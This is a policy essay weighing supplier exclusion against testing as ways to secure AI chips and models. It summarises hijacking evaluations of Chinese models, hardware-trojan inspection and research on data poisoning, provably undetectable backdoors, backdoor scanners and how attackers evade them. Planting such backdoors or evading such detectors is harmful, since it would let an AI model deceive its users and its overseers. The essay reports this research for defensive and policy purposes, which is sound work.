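CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) is the most useful evaluation for judging the effect of a model's origin. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Testers chose the most effective of 31 public hijacking attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes (emails, calendar events and documents). None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones.

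GLM-5.2's safeguards were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved developing working attacks on browser software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

### Whether the weaknesses come from origin or engineering

Chinese jurisdiction probably doesn't explain why DeepSeek's model was easy to hijack, because Z.ai works under the same laws and its model, GLM-5.2, resisted every public attack. It is more likely that DeepSeek put less work into security or had less success with it. The weakness would also be a poor way for a state to gain an advantage of its own, since a criminal in another country could hijack a DeepSeek agent as easily as a Chinese official could.

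The comparison between countries is not entirely even either. In the GLM-5.2 tests of security and safeguards, the closed American models ran with the extra protections their developers add around the model, while the Chinese models ran without any. CAISI chose these conditions because they match what users get from a public service and from a self-hosted model. This is useful to a buyer choosing between the two, but it mixes the effect of nationality with the effect of open weights. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with American ones of similar capability would better separate these effects. The 2025 evaluation included an American open-weight model, gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gives a single jailbreak figure for all the American models.

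Censorship is different, because it very probably does result from a model's origin. Chinese rules set pass rates for the content of a model's answers, so developers have to train their models to meet them. Just Security reports that CAISI has found each new Chinese model more closely aligned with the party's positions, in several languages. This supports one step of the argument for exclusion by showing that the Chinese state can shape what a developer puts into a model. But the state does this through published rules that apply to every public service in China, which does not show that it would secretly order developers to sabotage foreign customers. The censorship may hardly matter to a company that uses a model to sort invoices, but it could be reason enough for a news service or a school to choose another model.

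The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a request mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. An increase of that size would turn a rate of 20% into 30%. This finding, which Just Security also describes, is harder to interpret. Someone could have deliberately trained the model to do this, or it could be a side effect of training it to avoid those topics, which may disrupt its work whenever they come up. Researchers could learn more by training an American model to avoid an arbitrary set of topics and checking whether its code got worse in the same way.

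CAISI's published results show that some Chinese models have weak security and produce political content that reflects Chinese law. They do not show a deliberate backdoor or a case of a developer acting on a hostile order. Supporters of exclusion can reply that they never expected tests to show this, because their argument concerns orders that a government has not given yet.

Just Security recommends both testing and restrictions. It argues that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allies, and it proposes a common standard under which any model that passes would count as safe, wherever it came from. It adds that no Chinese model would come close to passing. That claim is too sweeping for hijacking, given GLM-5.2's results, but it may be right for the standard as a whole, which would also test for ideological alignment with a foreign adversary. That criterion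 would apply to every model in principle, but it would mainly exclude models from countries that censor them.

Officials may also exclude a supplier even when they have a test result for its product. Z.ai is based in China and is on the Commerce Department's Entity List under the name Zhipu. The Entity List is part of the Consolidated Screening List. The Secretary of Defense could therefore exclude GLM-5.2 under section 1532 after finding a national security risk, even though it resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models CAISI tested.

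### Nationality as a proxy

Critics object that nationality is a crude proxy for danger. A rule based on it misses attacks on friendly suppliers, such as Russian military intelligence's 2022 breach of a satellite provider. It also excludes suppliers that would never cause harm, and because ownership is often mixed, it has to set a threshold, such as a 20% stake held by High Flyer. A buyer who feels safe after removing Chinese products may check the remaining ones less carefully. US officials have also designated an American developer, Anthropic, as a supply chain risk, so governments do not use these powers only against foreign companies.

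Supporters of exclusion argue that examining a supplier's firmware cannot show what a government will order the supplier to do in five years' time. A company's promise to resist such orders is worth little if the law obliges it to obey. Country of origin is a crude measure of risk, but officials can establish it in advance and apply it to thousands of products without laboratory tests. A rule that names a company is also easy for contractors to follow.

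The reply is right about intent, but it overlooks what buyers can test, which is how much harm a supplier could do if it received an order. That depends on the supplier's access to the product after delivery:

| Component | What the supplier could do under orders | What the buyer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Model on the developer's servers | Change the answers, read customers' data or shut the service off | Little, except move to another model |
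| Accelerator with updatable firmware | Send a harmful update or withhold security fixes | Review updates before installing them and isolate the machines |
| Downloaded model weights | Nothing to the existing copy, but it could tamper with the next version | Keep the tested copy |
| Memory chip with no updatable firmware | Stop deliveries | Hold spares and find another maker |

The table leaves out anything hidden in the product before delivery, which is a problem with suppliers from any country. For the risks the table does cover, a government could exclude suppliers under a hostile state's control where they can access a critical system at will, and rely on testing and isolation where they cannot. This would take more work than keeping a list of banned suppliers, and someone would have to check that isolated machines stay isolated, but it would also produce fewer exclusions for other countries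 to retaliate against.

Some parts of the American act already come closer to this than others. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* requires intelligence agencies to remove the DeepSeek "application" and any successor application or service from their national security systems. Read literally, this requirement covers the products through which DeepSeek could collect data or change its answers. By contrast, Section 1532 covers everything DeepSeek develops, so a Pentagon analyst who wants to study DeepSeek's model weights on a disconnected computer needs a waiver from the Secretary.

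## The case against putting supply chain reviews in AI safety rules

Sceptics accept that a compromised chip or software package can do serious harm, but they would leave checking for it to procurement and cybersecurity law rather than AI safety rules. China's drafters ended up close to this position in 2025, when they dropped the supply chain clause from the national standard. Most published criticism addresses AI regulation in general and applies to supply chain reviews only by extension.

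### Whether other laws already do the job

A separate supply chain review under AI rules could easily require a power company's engineers to produce the same documents they already produce under cybersecurity rules. Melina Beykou notes in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that procurement and regulation already set basic cybersecurity requirements in defence and parts of critical infrastructure. The EU's NIS 2 Directive requires companies in critical sectors to manage security risks from their direct suppliers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that a high-risk AI system certified under the EU Cybersecurity Act counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them.

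Britain treats AI supply chain security as a branch of cybersecurity. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and contributes to a European standard. But the government wrote a separate code for AI because it thought AI differed from other software, for example in its exposure to poisoned training data.

Beykou herself does not think existing law is enough. AI supply chains often depend on managed services, other companies' models and earlier choices about data, which current requirements only partly cover. She would keep voluntary standards for low-risk uses and extend the binding rules further up the supply chain in defence and critical infrastructure. She is probably right about the gap, since a consumer chatbot may be neither critical infrastructure nor a government purchase. But lawmakers could close it by extending cybersecurity law, so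 the gap alone doesn't show that supply chain reviews belong in AI safety rules.

### What a chip review says about a model

Tracing every part of an AI chip does not show whether a chatbot running on it will help someone build a weapon, because a flawless chip runs dangerous models as well as safe ones. California's law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models), known as SB 53, focuses on this kind of behaviour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the conduct that can make a risk "catastrophic": expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escape from the control of the developer or user. On this view, a regulator with few specialists should have them test models instead of reading chip makers' paperwork.

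The best reply is that a behaviour test applies only to the model the tester saw, on the machine the tester used. Suppose a model refuses 97% of harmful requests in testing. Some of those refusals come from training, which is stored in the weights, and some may come from filters, which are separate programs that screen messages. Anyone who can change the weights can train the refusals away, and anyone who controls the server can switch off the filters or load a different model, after which the 97% figure would no longer apply to the running system.

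European and Californian lawmakers accept some of this reasoning. Under Recital 115, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory text, developers should consider circumvention of safety measures as well as theft when they protect a model. California's SB 53 covers unauthorised modification of model weights as well as their transfer.

The reply makes a good case for including integrity checks in safety rules, but a much weaker one for including supply disruptions and supplier ownership. If chip deliveries stop, the model still refuses the same requests, though an operator short of computing power might run fewer filters. A supplier's ownership matters to this argument only if the supplier could alter the machine or the model. An operator can also do many of the integrity checks without reviewing any supplier, by verifying the hash of the weights and requesting attestation from its servers, though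 it still has to trust the maker of the hardware root of trust.

### Where the EU and California put the matter

The EU and California rules below both make developers responsible for security, and neither requires a review of the companies that make the chips.

| Rule | Who has the duty | Dates | What the developer secures | Hardware suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | From 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The whole system, including pre-trained components | No review; providers consider the underlying infrastructure "as appropriate" |
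| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since 2 August 2025; enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The model and its physical infrastructure | No review |
| EU code of practice, security chapter | Providers of such models that sign it | Final text July 2025; voluntary | Mainly unreleased weights and the systems that hold them | No review, but it calls for some hardware protections |
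| California's SB 53 | Developers that train with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year | Since January 2026 | Unreleased weights | No review |

Article 15 was due to apply to many high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, with measures against poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components. Nolte and colleagues read it as requiring providers to assess each component separately, including any model from another company. They also note that its cybersecurity paragraph mentions only technical solutions, while NIS 2 also requires organisational measures. Vetting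 a supplier is largely an organisational measure, so Article 15 is a weak basis for requiring it. The closest Article 15 comes to addressing supply continuity is suggesting backup plans as a way to keep a system robust, but it does not cover whether the provider can replace its chips.

Article 55 covers fewer companies but more of their equipment. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* states that providers of the most advanced models must protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Recital 115, they could do this by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. A provider therefore has to guard its servers against intruders, but neither text calls for investigating who built them.

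The code of practice gives these providers one way to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the measures, which include:

- a register of every device and location that holds the weights;
- encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- trusted execution environments with attestation, "as appropriate";
- restricted access to data centres, with regular inspections.

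These measures rely on hardware but don't require anyone to assess its maker. The code's definition of an outside attacker also leaves out suppliers. The minimum outside threat in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy, is a non-state group comparable to ten experienced professionals. The group has several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the target. Providers must also plan for insiders and any other attackers they expect. A chip maker with a signed update channel already has a form of access, so a provider would have to add that threat on its own initiative.

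The code also exempts a model from the security commitment if a more capable one is available for anyone to download. This makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model, but less sense for tampering, because customers of a less capable chatbot can still be harmed if someone alters it.

SB 53 requires less than the code. According to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, large developers must publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer. The law sets no standard for that protection, though developers must follow the framework they publish. New York and Illinois have since passed frontier laws that also rely on safety frameworks and incident reports.

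None of these rules asks a developer whether it could still obtain chips next year, as China's 2024 clause did.

### Vague criteria and domestic firms

Governments tend to object when their companies are excluded, as China did over the EU's proposal and the United States did over Micron. If a rule leaves a phrase such as "supply chain security" undefined, officials can accept a domestic chip and question a foreign one with the same features.

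AI rules are often vaguely worded. Nolte and colleagues find that Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness in one paragraph and systems that are "as resilient as possible" in another. It also lists "model flaws" among the problems to address without defining them. They object that engineers will not know what to build, but they do not accuse officials of favouring European firms.

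Regulators can answer the charge by publishing tests that any company may take, but developing them is slow. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission asked for technical standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

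Moving supply chain reviews out of AI rules would not end favouritism either. China excluded Micron without using an AI rule. Companies need clear criteria, stated reasons and a right of appeal, whichever kind of law governs the reviews.

### The cost to smaller developers

A fixed-price review burdens small companies most. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, an article on a small trade site, attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra compliance costs for certain high-risk systems. The upper figure is about 4% of annual revenue for a company with €1 million in revenue and 0.004% for one with €1 billion. The estimate covers AI Act compliance in general and does not isolate supply chain work. The cheapest supply chain assessment from the Chinese state testing body costs 200,000 yuan, or about US$28,000, excluding the applicant's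 own staff costs for preparation. A similar review in Europe could therefore cost about as much as all the other compliance work at the low end of the estimate.

Industry groups made the broader complaint about SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless amended. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* summarises critics' fear that the requirements would burden developers and hold back innovation. In Europe, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) says that the Digital Omnibus only gave Brussels more time.

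Lawmakers have mostly responded with thresholds. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 from $100 million to $500 million, so small developers are exempt from its heavier duties. The experts who led drafting of the EU code's security chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk rules, but warned that the EU's computing threshold of 10^25 operations could soon cover hundreds of models. Thresholds also exempt the companies least able to detect a tampered model.

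Sharing reviews would reduce the cost more directly. If one laboratory reviews an accelerator and publishes the result, thousands of operators can rely on it at little or no cost. China's 2024 clause instead made every operator write its own assessment, even when many used the same chips.

### Release cycles and enforcement

AI developers release models faster than assessors can review them. The lowest level of the Chinese supply chain assessment takes at least 25 working days. A developer that updated its model every month and restarted the assessment each time would need at least 300 working days of assessment a year, more than a year contains. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), supports mandatory transparency partly because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can keep up. Beykou adds that suppliers continuously update components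 outside the deployer's control, which makes any assurance hard to enforce.

But a new model does not usually need a new data centre, so an assessor could review the accelerators and servers once, repeat the work when they change, and leave software and weights to automated checks that take minutes. The EU code already works roughly like this for safety reports. Providers update a report when something material changes, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models, but they need not repeat assessments that are still valid. The objection is therefore much stronger against a full review for every release than against a review of only the parts that have changed.

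Enforcement is a harder problem. CSET says in the introduction to its translation of the State Administration for Market Regulation's final standard on generative AI that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in China. CSET gives no data for this one-sentence judgement, and the standard had already lost its supply chain clause. The judgement still supports the sceptics by analogy, because if officials struggle to enforce rules that have numerical pass marks, they would probably struggle more with a supply chain duty that has none.

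Western enforcement has barely begun. The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models only in August 2026, and the leaders of the code's security chapter had urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. In California, legislators cut the maximum civil penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million and removed independent audits. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that state law sets no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. In September 2026 the governor ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification.

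There appears to be no study of whether supply chain reviews under AI safety rules have prevented any incident, or of what they cost. Chinese operators sent their assessments to the authorities, and Article 15 does not yet apply. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that when evidence on AI policy is lacking, acting early can entrench bad rules and waiting can leave people exposed. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence first. California's emergency services office must publish anonymised findings on safety incidents every year from January 2027, but these may include little about tampering, because altered weights count as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, or if the harm reaches the law's catastrophic threshold.

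## Whether an assessment can find a deliberately hidden flaw

Supporters of testing and supporters of exclusion first disagree about deliberately hidden flaws. They argue little about accidental ones. Careful testing has a fair chance of exposing a programmer's mistake in firmware, because the programmer isn't trying to get it past a test. Once somebody reports the mistake, scanners can find it in other products that use the same code. But someone planting a backdoor can read the test standard first and build the backdoor to pass. The firmware scan in T/CSAC 024-2025, for example, checks only for flaws that are already public.

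Researchers have therefore searched chips and models directly for hidden flaws. Some of their methods work well, but mostly under conditions a buyer cannot meet.

### Comparing a chip with its design

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuit. Designers assemble circuits from standard cells, small blocks that each perform a simple logical operation, and an attacker can add a cell or swap one for another. Puschner, Kison and colleagues (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*, 2023) tested whether they could find such changes by comparing electron microscope images of chips with the design files. They used chips from four manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations.

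Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips* describes a test in which one team made ten changes to the design files for each chip, and a second team searched for them without knowing where they were. The first team changed the files because the chips already existed. Changing either the files or the chip creates a mismatch between the two.

| Generation | Cells on the chip | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
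|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The second team found 37 of the 40 changes. It also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, few enough that a person could check them by eye. All three misses were on the newest chip, where the team found every added cell but only three of the six swapped ones. Puschner and colleagues hoped that cleaner images and better software would prevent such misses.

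Later work on the same images only partly supports that hope. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) presents a better comparison method that missed none of the original changes. But the first team had chosen its swaps at random, and a careful attacker would choose cells that look alike. In the 28 nm images, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different things but that they could not tell apart with their method. They conclude that better images of this kind would not solve the problem and expect it to get worse in newer generations.

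To show what such a swap could do, they designed, but did not manufacture, a small processor in which two swapped cells give every program the highest privileges. Software on such a chip could bypass secure boot and read secret keys. An honest designer can guard against this by avoiding the look-alike cells, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% in the 28 nm design.

An AI accelerator would take much longer to inspect than these test chips. The 28 nm chip had slightly less than one square millimetre of circuitry to photograph. The main chip in Nvidia's H200 covers roughly 800 square millimetres, so one microscope working at the same speed would need more than three years. The H200's features are also much smaller, which would slow the work further. An inspector could use several microscopes, or photograph only the most sensitive areas, such as the root of trust, and accept that changes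 elsewhere would go unnoticed.

### What a buyer of foreign chips lacks

The inspectors in these studies had the original design files. A company that buys accelerators normally doesn't have them, because they are among a chip designer's most valuable secrets.

Even with the files, the method would not reveal a backdoor that the designer had put in the design, because the chip would match the files. Both studies assume that the design itself can be trusted. Nvidia could use the method to check whether TSMC had manufactured its chips faithfully, but a Chinese operator could not use it to check Nvidia.

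A buyer without the files can still compare chips with one another. This could expose a chip that someone swapped in a warehouse, but not a change that the designer or manufacturer made to every chip, because all the chips would match.

### How many chips to inspect

Photographing a chip this way destroys it, so a buyer can inspect only a sample of the chips. X-ray imaging can leave the chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the methods that show fine enough detail need a particle accelerator.

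If a share *p* of the chips in a large batch are altered, the probability that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of including one, the buyer needs to sample *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) chips. The last column of the table assumes that inspection detects only half of the altered chips in the sample, roughly the success rate for swapped cells at 28 nm in 2023.

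| Share of chips altered | Sample needed with perfect inspection | Sample needed if inspection misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The hypothetical operator with 10,000 accelerators could perhaps afford to destroy 300 of them to check whether 1% had been altered. If only 0.1% had been altered, or ten chips, it would have to destroy about 2,600 for a 95% chance of finding one, which is fewer than in the table because the batch has only 10,000 chips. If an intelligence service had altered a single chip, a sample of 300 would have a 3% chance of including it.

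Sampling therefore works best against widespread tampering and worst against an attacker who intercepts a few chips on their way to a particular customer. If a manufacturer altered every chip, examining one would be enough, provided the inspector had an unaltered design to compare it with and could recognise the change.

Electrical tests are cheaper than physical inspection and leave the chip intact, so a buyer can run them on every unit. But a trojan can stay inactive until a rare condition occurs, and Dorschel and colleagues warn that realistic testing may never produce that condition. They recommend electrical tests as a supplement to physical inspection.

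### How little poisoned data a backdoor needs

A model has no design file that describes its intended behaviour in detail. The developer chooses the training data and method, and training produces the weights. Someone who can influence the training data may therefore be able to plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers. In this attack, called data poisoning, the attacker adds examples in which a trigger, usually a rare phrase, comes before the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns the connection.

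Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data.

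The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Souly and colleagues suggest that attacks get easier as training sets grow, since an attacker has more places to insert roughly the same number of documents. Many people had expected large models to be safer because clean text would dilute the poisoned documents.

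They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

These experiments don't show that 250 web pages would compromise a leading chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the models were much smaller than the most capable ones. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training developers do before release. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor.

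But the results weaken the case for relying on a supplier's nationality. Developers everywhere train on text from the public web, so a hostile state could try to poison an American model without controlling any of its suppliers, and excluding Chinese developers would not prevent this.

### Backdoors that are provably undetectable

An assessor cannot find a trigger by trying phrases at random. A typical small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words and word fragments), which allows 125 trillion possible three-token sequences. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. Better methods look for traces of the backdoor in the model's outputs, internal activity or weights.

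In some cases there may be no trace that anyone could find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for deciding on loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two results about whether the bank could discover this:

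- **The bank can only query the model.** The company can plant a backdoor in any model so that the bank has no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes that nobody can forge digital signatures, on which much of computer security already depends.
- **The bank has the weights and the training data.** For two simple kinds of neural network, the bank still cannot tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

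Neither kind of network in the second result is a large language model. Other researchers have since extended such results to larger image models and, for one class of deep networks, to assessors with unlimited computing power, according to a summary in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026). The theorems rule out a general test that finds every backdoor in every model, but they don't show that anyone has hidden a backdoor this well in a commercial chatbot or that doing so would be easy.

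Goldwasser and colleagues also considered defences that do not require finding the backdoor. The bank could demand proof that the company had trained the model correctly, using random numbers the company did not choose. This would cost the company considerably more than ordinary training, and it doesn't suit a bank that is also paying for the company's expertise. The bank could train the model a little further, but some backdoors survive that. Or it could add random noise to each application to mask the tiny changes, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large those changes are.

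*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports a more recent, encouraging result about attackers who can only poison data. It considers backdoors with a secret rule for deciding which inputs are triggers. The attacker labels training examples according to the rule so that the model learns it. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the model, so the attack fails. Consistent with this prediction, experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters found no set-up in which a backdoor worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the defender.

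However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which investigators may have after an attack but an assessor checking a model before purchase usually doesn't. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover developers who tamper with the weights or the random numbers, as in the loan example.

Together, the two results suggest that a developer can hide a backdoor better than an outsider can. An outsider who slips documents into the training data has limited ways to hide one. A developer acting on a government's orders controls the whole training process and could in principle use the stronger methods. Supporters of exclusion worry mainly about such developers, and testing offers the least assurance against them.

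### What current detectors find

Several methods published in 2026 find many ordinary backdoors. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the unwanted behaviour. It works in three steps:

1. The scanner prompts the model to repeat text that it has memorised. Backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the trigger may appear in this text.
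2. It picks out suspicious phrases and gives them to the model again.
3. It ranks the phrases by their effects. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, the mechanism that decides which parts of the input matter most, and to make the output unusually predictable.

The assessor does not need to recover the exact trigger phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, and that in some models a single token is enough.

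Other detectors compare a fine-tuned model with the original. Khilar compares their weights to find tokens that fine-tuning affected unusually strongly, so the assessor never has to run the suspect model. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for poisoning that has no trigger phrase and instead affects a whole type of task, such as writing verse. It finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most, then searches the model's answers for recurring content that the original never produces.

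| Method | What the assessor needs | Poisoned models identified | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files | 36 of 41 with a fixed response to the trigger | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar | The weights, the original model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Access to the model and the original, and a list of possible tasks | 56 of 108, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked well | 1 of 30 |

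The methods were tested against different attacks on different models, so their scores do not show which method is better. The samples of clean models are also small. Even if the Microsoft scanner wrongly flagged 20% of clean models, it would have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none in a sample of 13.

The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. Insecure code is closer to what a spy or criminal would want than a fixed phrase is. The tests covered models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner also needs the model's files. A Chinese operator could therefore use it for the backdoor inspections that GB/T 45654-2025 requires if the operator ran an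 open-weight model itself, but not if it reached the model through another company's servers.

Memorisation may reveal too little to expose a hidden flaw. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the memorisation approach on a backdoored model of their own and found only weak evidence. Their alternative trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for prompts on which the two still differ. It ranked prompts related to the hidden behaviour well above chance for all eight backdoored models they report. However, it only produces a list of prompts that a person must still investigate, and it requires a second model that the assessor already trusts.

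Khilar gives the clearest warning about attackers who know the test. The method withstood several attempts at evasion. It still identified the trigger in 12 of 14 models where the attacker had avoided changing the parts that the method reads. But two kinds of attack defeated it completely. In the more effective one, the backdoor still worked every time and the model was as accurate as before on ordinary questions. The experiments used models of less than a billion parameters. Khilar also cites the TrojAI programme's conclusion that analysing weights works much less well on large, complex models.

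Sun and colleagues' method depends on a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one. When they removed the poisoned task, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

An operator may do better by monitoring a model while it runs, which can catch a backdoor that passed every earlier inspection. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes simple detectors that read a model's internal activity and predict when it is about to act on a hidden goal. They scored above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%, although the researchers built them without using the trigger or examples of the harmful behaviour. Anthropic planted the backdoors itself, so the result may not carry over to an attacker who trains a model to avoid such detectors.

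### What attestation adds

Attestation can give a customer some assurance that the product they use matches the one a laboratory tested. If the laboratory reviewed a particular firmware version, the customer can request a signed report from each accelerator to check that it is running that version. An attacker who substitutes altered firmware after the review must also defeat the attestation.

Neither a signature nor the report shows that the reviewed version was harmless. But a hostile update from the real manufacturer will appear as a new version, so a customer who accepts only reviewed versions can reject it. This helps against a supplier acting on new orders, as long as the customer can wait for the review.

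Attestation also depends on the chip that signs the report. An altered chip of the kind that Dorschel and colleagues designed could expose the signing keys, and whoever had those keys could forge reports.

An attacker may not need to alter the chip. In October 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks on the protected environments in Intel and AMD server processors, including WireTap and TEE.fail. Using fairly cheap equipment attached to a server's memory, the researchers recovered secret keys, including those used to sign attestation reports. The attacks required physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not promise to protect against such attacks. A company renting a server therefore still needs to trust anyone who can open it, including the cloud provider's staff, even though attestation is supposed to reduce that need.

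### What a passed test is worth

A clean scan lowers a buyer's risk but does not eliminate it. Suppose 1% of the models on offer have a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of backdoors, roughly the Microsoft scanner's rate, without flagging any clean models. Among 10,000 models, the scanner finds 88 of the 100 with backdoors. The other 12 are among the 9,912 models that pass, so a buyer's risk falls from one in 100 to about one in 800.

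If attackers prepare for the scanner and half of them can evade it completely, it finds only 44 of the 100 backdoors, and about one in 180 models that pass has a backdoor. If all of them can evade it, a pass gives the buyer no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

If a product passes a good assessment, a buyer can reasonably believe that it has none of the known flaws the assessors looked for, and that a careless or poorly equipped attacker probably hasn't tampered with it. A pass is weak evidence that a capable attacker who knew the test hasn't hidden a flaw, and even weaker evidence if that attacker designed the chip or trained the model.

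Supporters of testing value published tests because any maker can prepare for them, but attackers can prepare for them too. Assessors could publish the requirements and keep some of their methods for finding backdoors secret. That would make evasion harder, but a maker that failed would find the result harder to challenge, and a foreign maker might suspect that the assessors had failed it for political reasons.

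Supporters of exclusion are right that a supplier under suspicion cannot clear itself by passing tests. Neither can suppliers from friendly countries, whose chips may be handled by many companies and whose models learn from the public web. An operator that excludes every hostile supplier still needs to limit what any one component can do, for instance by giving a model that reads emails from strangers no access to passwords or payments.

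## Whether export controls make foreign chips less trustworthy

A Chinese operator cannot inspect an Nvidia accelerator closely enough to rule out a hidden function. Its trust in the chip therefore depends heavily on what it expects Nvidia and the US government to do, and export controls change that expectation. The United States introduced them to limit China's access to computing power, but they also set off a sequence of reactions:

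1. The United States restricts an accelerator. Chinese operators can no longer count on deliveries, so their government has a reason to ask about supply, as it did in the 2024 continuity clause.
2. Chinese companies still want the chip, so smugglers can sell it at a profit.
3. American officials and legislators look for ways to find out where exported chips are.
4. Chinese officials treat the prospect of tracking as a security reason to avoid American chips, including those that the United States still allows.

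Smuggling also puts component integrity at risk, since brokers may not know where a chip has been.

### The H20 summons

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to stay within the 2023 US limits on chip performance. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator, the CAC, summoned the company to explain the "backdoor security risks" of H20s sold in China and to submit supporting documents.

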